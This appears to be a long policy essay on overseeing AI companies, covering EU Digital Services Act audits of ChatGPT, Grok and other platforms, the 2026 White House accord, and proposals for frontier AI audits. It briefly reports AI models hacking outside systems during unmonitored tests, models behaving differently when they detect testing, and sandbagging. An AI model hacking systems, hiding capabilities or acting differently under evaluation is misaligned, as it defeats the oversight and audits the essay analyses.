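Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the independence rules described in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the company for more than ten years in a row. If the audit finds faults, the company must publish a response.

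Researchers can check some of this themselves. Those who pass official vetting can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to data that is already publicly accessible on the service. The right to public data will be less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for model providers. If OpenAI earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, or about 22 days of revenue.

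### ChatGPT, a search engine that often doesn't search

OpenAI has to publish how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search feature. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest figure, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures.

| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
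| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | about 120 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI announced the third figure, far above the threshold, in October 2025. The Commission hoped to decide on ChatGPT's status in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That deadline is about 15 months after OpenAI's announcement, and the search feature gained some 65 million EU users in the first 12 of those months. Unlike a compute threshold, a user threshold takes effect only once tens of millions of people are exposed to a service's risks.

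ChatGPT doesn't fit the law's categories well, which probably explains some of the delay. The law describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do that, people can make it their browser's default search engine, and OpenAI had filed reports under the general rules for search engines since 2024. But ChatGPT often answers from what the model learned in training, without searching, and it writes new text where a traditional search engine lists pages. The GPT Store, with its user-made chatbots, looks more like an online platform, which stores what its users provide and shows it to the public.

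The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the designation decision doesn't appear to separate the chatbot's functions, and that nobody yet knows whether it covers ordinary chat. They see a case for including ordinary chat, because the law requires a company to assess "related systems" along with the designated service.

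OpenAI's duties depend on whether ChatGPT's chat function counts as a "related system" of its search function. Suppose a teenager talks to ChatGPT every night about wanting to die, and the model never searches the web. If chat is a related system, OpenAI must assess the risk to the teenager, reduce it and let an auditor check the work. If it isn't, OpenAI could report thoroughly on the quality of its search results and omit these conversations. The broader reading makes more sense, since people use both functions in the same window and often in the same conversation. The Commission also listed risks to minors and mental well-being among those the newly designated services must assess.

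The designation also covers advertising. OpenAI announced a few weeks earlier that it would sell advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will have to assess the risks of its advertising system and publish a searchable record of the advertisements.

ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive this status. Google's Gemini app did not have it at that point, although Google Search and its AI-written answers were already covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data to investigate whether those answers take readers away from news sites.

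The user count also leaves out people who use a model through another company's product, such as patients using a clinic's chatbot. Anthropic could therefore affect many more Europeans than it counts as users.

### The assessment that X may not have made

X, Elon Musk's social network, built the Grok chatbot into its service. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could give Grok a photo of a real person and have it produce a sexualised version. The Decoder reported that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days (*European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

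The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. It said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised" and that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced them. It would also examine whether X had assessed Grok's functions before launching them and sent the Commission the report. The Commission has not said that X failed to do so. It also widened a case, open since December 2023, about the risks from X's recommendation system.

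Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read X's three yearly risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok, even if X calls it a separate product, because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right, since people used Grok on X to make images and then shared them there. The Commission's decision could also settle how much of ChatGPT OpenAI must assess, because that also depends on what counts as a related system.

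Including Grok in its risk assessment might not have been enough. One of X's reports described child sexual abuse material as a difficult area but rated its spread a "low risk item" and considered the risk under control. A company that believed this could have written a short, reassuring assessment of Grok and then launched it, because the law doesn't require the Commission to approve new features.

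The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December, more than ten months after opening it. That week, a separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the first one. A ban does have the advantage that officials only have to show that a tool makes such images, not that a company's assessment was inadequate.

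### What the auditors checked

The first 19 very large services published their audits in late 2024. Albert (2025) reviewed all of them in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* for the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits.

When the auditors reviewed the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, they mostly checked whether the company had a documented process and had listed a safeguard for each risk it identified. They rarely asked whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Most of their conclusions were favourable. At least three audits recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but none of the three named a feature that should have had one.

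Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on these duties. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but didn't produce it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired another auditor, BDO, for the second year. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

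BDO was following guidance from an industry group of large audit firms. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence an auditor hasn't seen. In the first year, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received no conclusion on their risk duties for the same reason. That caution is understandable, but it can let the companies most likely to have broken the rules avoid an auditor's verdict. If X's auditor keeps to this practice, the next audit will probably not say whether X assessed Grok adequately.

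Zornetta studied the same 19 audits and counted how many requirements each service met. Wikipedia met all 77 that applied to it, and Booking.com met 33 of 80. X met 72 of 83, so a service can meet most of its requirements and still neglect the most important risks. Zornetta also found that most auditors relied heavily on the companies' own documents and did little independent testing.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a closer study of the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covered rules on recommendations and advertising rather than the risk assessments. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how YouTube tells children from adults, but gave no method or error rate. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram accepted whatever age users had entered. TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't confirm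 whether its recommendation settings had worked all year, because the system kept changing. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without published evidence. They worked from public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence.

They recommend that auditors simulate users and record how the system responds. This method would suit ChatGPT because an auditor could pose as teenagers in thousands of test conversations and repeat them after each update. Auditors who only confirmed that OpenAI has a policy on teenagers would learn little about what the model tells teenagers.

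### Whether the duty has changed what companies do

The second round of reports came out in November 2025. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared it with the first and found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. According to EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, the companies still mostly blamed outsiders, such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and seldom considered how the design of their own services contributed. Compact (2026) counts 19 negative opinions among 23 services in the second round of audits, though a service can receive a negative opinion for failing just one of dozens of requirements.

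Meta is the clearest example of a company that identified a risk without controlling it. On 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out the European Commission's case against the company over scam advertisements. These had appeared billions of times on screens in the EU, some with AI-generated images of famous people recommending investments. Meta had named the risk in its yearly reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

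An official report was more favourable. It listed many risks on large platforms but found the companies' measures against them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. Companies may also have dropped or redesigned features after an internal assessment, which outsiders would rarely hear about.

Most of the known changes followed pressure from the Commission. For example, TikTok launched a rewards programme in the EU without first assessing its risks. The programme gave people points for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it after the Commission intervened. Because TikTok had a duty to assess the risks, the Commission could act on the missing assessment without first having to prove that the programme was addictive.

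In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. Among goods that an independent organisation bought from Temu for the Commission, a very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, this was only the second fine under the law, after one of €120 million against X for breaking transparency rules.

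The Temu case suggests that a duty to assess works better when the regulator gathers its own evidence and compares it with the company's report. The Commission could do the same with ChatGPT by running test conversations before it reads OpenAI's first assessment. Waiting for the auditor would be unwise because the first 19 services published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On that timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would be published in spring 2028.

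## The White House accord of September 2026

The US federal government has asked the largest developers for promises instead of imposing duties like the EU's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a page of commitments on how the companies will check their own models and let outsiders check them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, so later statements about the accord name SpaceX instead. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most people call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains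 that "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for AI, under an executive order that Trump signed the same day.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord. Both had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Inflection, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The 2026 accord has no threshold for computing power, revenue or users, and it binds only the companies that signed it. Microsoft therefore has no commitments under it, however many people use its models, and a start-up that had not signed would have none even if its model were four months behind the best.

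### Four layers of checking

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. The first layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developer intends. It must do this during both training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

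That last commitment responds to the summer's break-ins, and it fits them better than existing laws do. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers research models. The accord covers training and applies even if no one is hurt. Much less of it deals with ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

Under the second layer, the company must empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. The text doesn't specify whether this team can stop a test or a release. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A team without the power to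 stop a test or a release could only have repeated those warnings, which would probably have changed little.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. In the ransom example, a company might design a safeguard to block 70% of dangerous requests, and an auditor could confirm that it does, even though the company would still be over its own risk limit. OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so an auditor who checked only whether the software worked where OpenAI used it could have missed the main problem.

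The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and ensures the company fixes what they find. Its independence depends on who elects the directors. Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who blocked a release he wanted could lose their seats.

### What the law adds in corporate finance

These layers closely resemble the checks on a listed company's accounts. The company has controls to stop errors and theft, internal auditors test the controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But in finance, American law and stock exchange rules support most of these layers.

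| Layer | What the accord requires | What law and exchange rules add for company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models and prevent unintended access to other systems | Managers assess the controls every year, and the chief executive and finance chief personally certify the accounts |
| Internal checking | A team empowered to see that the controls work | The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function |
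| External audit | An assessment by an independent auditor or evaluator | A registered firm audits the accounts every year under published standards, and investors can read its opinion |
| Board oversight | An independent committee that receives reports | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor |

A financial auditor also compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. Under the accord, each company sets the internal standards that its auditor will check, though the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

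Much of the American law dates from the collapse of Enron, an energy company, in 2001. Enron had internal controls, an audit committee and an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. The accord has no comparable penalty for an executive who tells the board that a model is safe when it isn't.

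### Dates for hiring an auditor, but not for finishing an audit

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the resulting dates that evening in a post on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

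| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

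The last commitment has the weakest wording. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore meet this commitment by trying to arrange a meeting, even if none took place.

Stan points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit. The companies also set no date for giving an auditor's report to the board, publishing any of it or correcting the faults the auditor finds. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that day, before the auditor had seen any model. The standards are due a month later, and the committee could meet the same day, so its first review might cover standards that were only hours old, with no findings from the auditor.

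Still, the December dates improve the accord. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name, and a refusal would be informative. Without them, a company could have claimed for years to be working on appointing one.

### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine, and it could keep selling its models. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but those agencies would have no obvious reason to pursue a company for skipping an audit.

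The government has used much stronger powers outside the accord. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. Officials could threaten similar action against a company that ignored its commitments. But no rule links such action to broken commitments, so a company can't know what would happen if it missed an audit, and the public can't know whether officials are treating every company alike.

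The public knows even less about a separate voluntary framework from August, under which the government can review frontier models before launch. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't see which models or thresholds it includes. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to release the framework in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September. The accord is at least public, so people can compare what the companies do with what they signed.

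### The argument over self-policing

Part of Trump's case, as he told reporters, is that the models are so complex that it is hard to bring in someone from outside to examine them. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

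The companies know their models best. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, credits Anthropic with writing useful rules for itself before any regulator understood the technology well enough to do so. Companies can also make promises faster than Congress can pass laws. The six companies agreed on the accord about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, while Congress had passed nothing. Because all six made the same promise, none has to worry about being the only one paying for an auditor. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, also called it a start.

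Gadinis thinks self-regulation is weakest at monitoring, because a company that discovers its own failure is tempted to hide it. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before the public did. With AI, even insiders may not know about a failure. Gadinis cites Anthropic's warnings to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

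Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm that unsafe decisions do to Americans. "Only" goes too far, because an auditor with good access might find a serious fault even under a voluntary agreement. But Pascal is right about the incentives. The accord makes it easier for a company to be careful if its competitors are careful too, but gives it no way to find out whether they are. Trump's point about complexity supports hiring expert auditors, as the companies have agreed to do, but it isn't a reason for those auditors to answer only to the companies.

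### Could someone else enforce it?

A promise without penalties can still have legal consequences if a company makes false statements about keeping it. Suppose that in February 2027 a listed developer tells investors, "We have hired an external auditor and our safety controls meet the accord's standards." If it has hired nobody, the claim about the auditor is false, and investors who lost money because they relied on it could sue. The claim about safety controls is harder to challenge, because the company wrote the standards and an investor would need internal documents to show that it hadn't met them. If the company had said only that it aimed to convene a committee, an investor would have to show that it never intended to.

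This works best against companies with public shareholders. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing, but American law also bans fraud in private share sales, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In either case, a company whose servers an agent had attacked could not use these laws.

Consumer protection regulators could use a similar argument. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a memo that lists the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) consumer protection powers among the more promising existing federal powers over frontier AI. Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed agencies that could act. California is already trying this approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of misleading people about how carefully it tested its models.

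SB 53 offers a more direct route because it obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. If Google's framework said that an external auditor would examine its controls every year, the attorney general could sue Google for skipping a year. The accord doesn't require any company to put such a commitment in its framework. A cautious lawyer might advise against doing so, and against saying much about the accord in public, because every specific statement gives somebody a reason to sue. Indirect enforcement therefore works mainly against companies that make detailed promises and then lie, and does little about a company that says nothing and does the minimum.

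### Bills that would go further

The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have gone further than the accord. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, had proposed a bill that would create an AI safety board and impose daily fines. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft and the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, both from earlier in the year, also remain proposals.

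Daily fines suit commitments like those in the accord, because a company that hasn't hired an auditor is in breach every day until it does. If a thorough testing programme cost $50 million a year, any fine above about $137,000 a day would make skipping it more expensive than doing it. The fine would have to be much larger to persuade a company to hold back a profitable model. If a month's delay cost OpenAI 5% of that month's sales, as in the earlier example, the fine would have to exceed $5 million a day.

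Congress would also have to decide what it was making compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted in June that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The accord has the same weakness, but a company can revise a voluntary standard in a week, while a badly written legal standard could last for years. Congress therefore has good reason to set the duty and the penalty itself and let an expert body write the tests.

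None of these proposals has much time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and lawmakers would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one. By that date the companies should have hired their auditors, though their minimum standards are due four weeks later.

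## What an outside audit would have to contain

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported. The accord leaves open what those auditors should examine and how much the companies must show them. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, and 47 co-authors had proposed detailed answers in January in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper came out alongside the launch of the nonprofit institute AVERI, according to Fortune (2026). The co-authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani, who had taken different views of company-level thresholds. Others work for METR, Apollo Research and similar groups that already test models and would get more work if developers had to undergo audits.

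### How an audit differs from a model test

A model test measures what one model can do or tends to do, such as how many practice networks it can break into. In an audit, as the paper defines it, the auditor checks whether a company's statements about safety and security are true. The auditor also judges the company's systems and practices against laws, industry practice and the company's own policies. Both tasks require information that the public can't see.

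Checking a company's statements achieves little if the company has stated very little. A developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before a release would pass easily. Judging the company against standards should solve this, but the paper concedes that current regulations contain few substantive ones. SB 53, for example, lets each company write its own framework. An auditor who finds a weak framework may have only industry practice to compare it with, and the company can dispute what industry practice is.

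The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour that nobody intended, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm from people's relationships with chatbots, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. It compares this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and finds that the list covers everything except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm. The list therefore fits past harm well, but the database can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

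For each risk, an auditor would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how people in the company make decisions. Someone who tests only the main product may commit what the paper calls an abstraction error, drawing a conclusion about the whole company from one part of it. The public chatbot may refuse to help a hacker while the company's own researchers use an unfiltered version with access to more tools. A thief who copies a model from a badly guarded server also escapes the filters. Hardware records help because a large block of unexplained computing time may have gone into a model the auditor doesn't know about.

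Testing OpenAI's research model in June 2026 would have shown that it was good at hacking, an ability OpenAI was already trying to measure. An auditor who asked which internal tests were monitored, and checked the answer against the logs, could have discovered before the attack on Hugging Face that these tests had no monitoring.

### Which companies to audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing developers whose models or systems are no more than a year behind the best. It selects developers by capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability is more closely related to risk and people understand the newest capabilities least. Auditing these developers also saves effort, since many other products depend on their models. An audit of the clinic's health chatbot would be hard to trust if nobody had audited the model it runs on.

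A threshold based on time could cover too few models. To be less than a year behind, a model has to beat the best model of a year ago. If progress stalled, last year's best would be nearly as good as this year's, and very few models would qualify. A dangerous specialised biology model could also fall outside the definition, because it would do badly on general benchmarks. The co-authors acknowledge both problems and suggest that lawmakers could add other thresholds.

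The paper recommends a light audit for all frontier developers and a deeper one for the most advanced, which might mean companies that came within three months of the best in the past year. Of the four invented firms compared earlier, the giant would get the deeper audit, and the start-up would get the lighter one because it is four months behind. The popular app would get neither unless it had significantly extended the abilities of the model it runs on. The open-weight lab is capable enough to qualify, but much of the method wouldn't suit it because the paper deals mainly with models kept on the developer's own servers.

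### Four levels of assurance

Assurance is the confidence an outsider can reasonably place in an auditor's conclusion. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and the auditor gets more access at each successive level.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, some internal documents and a few interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | The company's own statements may be false, and its other models may be worse |
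| Moderate | Months. Also samples of training and test logs, safety analyses, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across departments | The company did the tests it reported and followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems may exist in areas the auditor didn't sample, or managers may be hiding something |
| High | Years. All models, training data and safety-related internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The company has no large secret training runs, and most corner-cutting would come to light | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
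| Very high | Continuous. Several separate audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it wants to cheat | Somebody may have invented a new way to cheat |

Limited assurance was already possible in January 2026. The co-authors expected moderate assurance to become practical by the middle of the year, and high assurance perhaps in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They thought very high assurance was not yet feasible, though they could imagine the United States and China needing it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

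Even a sound conclusion can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. The paper therefore proposes attaching conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and filter settings, and downgrading it automatically when something important changes. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year and each major release as it happens, while software monitors the live product continuously.

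### One claim, from the system card to the staff interviews

If a company claims that its new model does not give meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the auditor first has to make the claim precise. The auditor needs to establish whether the claim is about helping a student or a trained biologist, whether the model is being compared with a search engine or with last year's models, and whether its filters are switched on.

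Someone who has only public documents can judge whether the company's conclusion follows from the test results in its system card, but can't tell whether the company ran ten tests and published only the six that went well.

Anyone with an account can also question the public version of the model. If it refuses every request, the tester learns that the safeguards work against those requests, but not what the model knows. If 300 varied attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That could still mean almost 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and a determined attacker may try something the testers didn't think of.

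An auditor working at the limited level can switch the filters off, read the model's written reasoning and use test questions the company has never seen. After three weeks the auditor might write, "We found no evidence that this model gives a beginner meaningful help." That is much better evidence than a string of refusals, but a more skilled tester might get more out of the model, or the model might have scored low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

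With internal records, the auditor can compare every test the company ran with those it published, and rerun some of them. Release checklists and decision records would show whether specialists objected and who overruled them. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. A biologist on the staff might mention that participants in a trial had too little time, or that a manager dropped the hardest test. The auditor would also check whether customers are using the model the company tested and whether some get a version with weaker filters. If these checks found no problems, the auditor could conclude, "The company ran the tests it described, we reproduced a sample, and it followed its own rules for this release."

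Auditors at the two highest levels could extend that conclusion to models that only the staff use, and eventually to a company that was trying to deceive them. But access can't settle a scientific question that is still open. An auditor who read all the data from Anthropic's long biology trial would have found the results as ambiguous as the company did. The auditor would have to conclude that nobody knows the answer, and the company's framework has to specify what happens then.

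### Protecting the company's secrets and the auditor's

To check the biology claim, an auditor may need an unfiltered model, details of its training, and test questions that could help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored company computers, under nondisclosure agreements with penalties. The company could also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees everything. Businesses already do something similar before a merger, when a separate team reads a competitor's confidential records and keeps them from colleagues who could exploit them.

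Software may eventually do part of this work. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried out a system that lets an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's information, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model to answer them safely, which would make the test useless. Under the paper's proposal, companies would promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a model has learned it.

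Publication is harder, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep private. The paper proposes giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, so it matters a great deal who the auditor depends on.

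### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord for not defining who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from stricter qualifications. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless auditors may undercut careful ones. Sullivan has a similar interest, but the worry is reasonable. If two auditors satisfy the accord and one does half the work for half the price, many companies will prefer the cheaper one.

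The company can also influence the result by choosing the audit's scope. Desai imagines an evaluator who agrees to look at very little and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. In the biology example, an auditor who examined only the public chatbot could truthfully pass a company that sells an unfiltered version to selected customers. The paper recommends that auditors be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, and that they list in the report whatever they left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it.

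Desai also worries that a firm may audit safeguards it helped design. Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was checking work it had helped create and had a second income to protect. The later ban on most such consulting would have removed only about half of Andersen's income from Enron, and the remaining $25 million would still have been a strong reason to keep the client happy. AI developers should therefore not be able to buy advice and an audit from the same firm, and someone other than the developer should control the auditor's fee.

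Accountants in other fields treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a possible threat to independence. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the accord, all paying the same, would get 17% of its income from each. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry body that collects a levy could pay instead. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $4 million a year from OpenAI at its third-quarter rate of revenue, and $50,000 from a company with $500 million in revenue. If the body that collected the money also chose the auditors, developers couldn't choose a lenient one. The paper reports little evidence on how well the alternatives work, so it doesn't recommend a particular system.

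A company that receives a bad report could show it to the board and publish nothing. Most auditors are far smaller than the companies they examine, so they may also soften their findings for fear that a client will sue if its share price falls. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards, but warns that this protection mustn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

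Government auditors would avoid the problem of fees, but the co-authors prefer private ones. Agencies struggle to match technology salaries and keep up with new models, and private auditors make politically motivated investigations less likely. The co-authors would still have a public body inspect the auditors and revoke the credentials of bad ones, as a board created after Enron does for accounting firms. Without a strong inspector, private auditors might mostly check whether a process exists on paper, as the auditors of Europe's largest online platforms did.

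### What outside reviewers have seen so far

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that until 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those who got a model early often had only days to test it. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. In a few pilots, METR and Apollo Research had deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and to versions that don't refuse requests. As far as the co-authors knew, all of this deeper access had included only one staff interview.

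In 2025, outside experts reviewed drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and sent back criticisms and recommendations. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Because METR had read an unredacted version of a relevant document, it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The paper counts this review among the first audits with limited assurance. OpenAI and Anthropic also assessed each other's models, though a competitor is not really an independent auditor. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers couldn't judge their expertise or independence. Meta, xAI and Mistral used outside assessors less consistently.

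OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack in 2026, but excluded its own safeguards and response from the scope. Anthropic gave outsiders broader access. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

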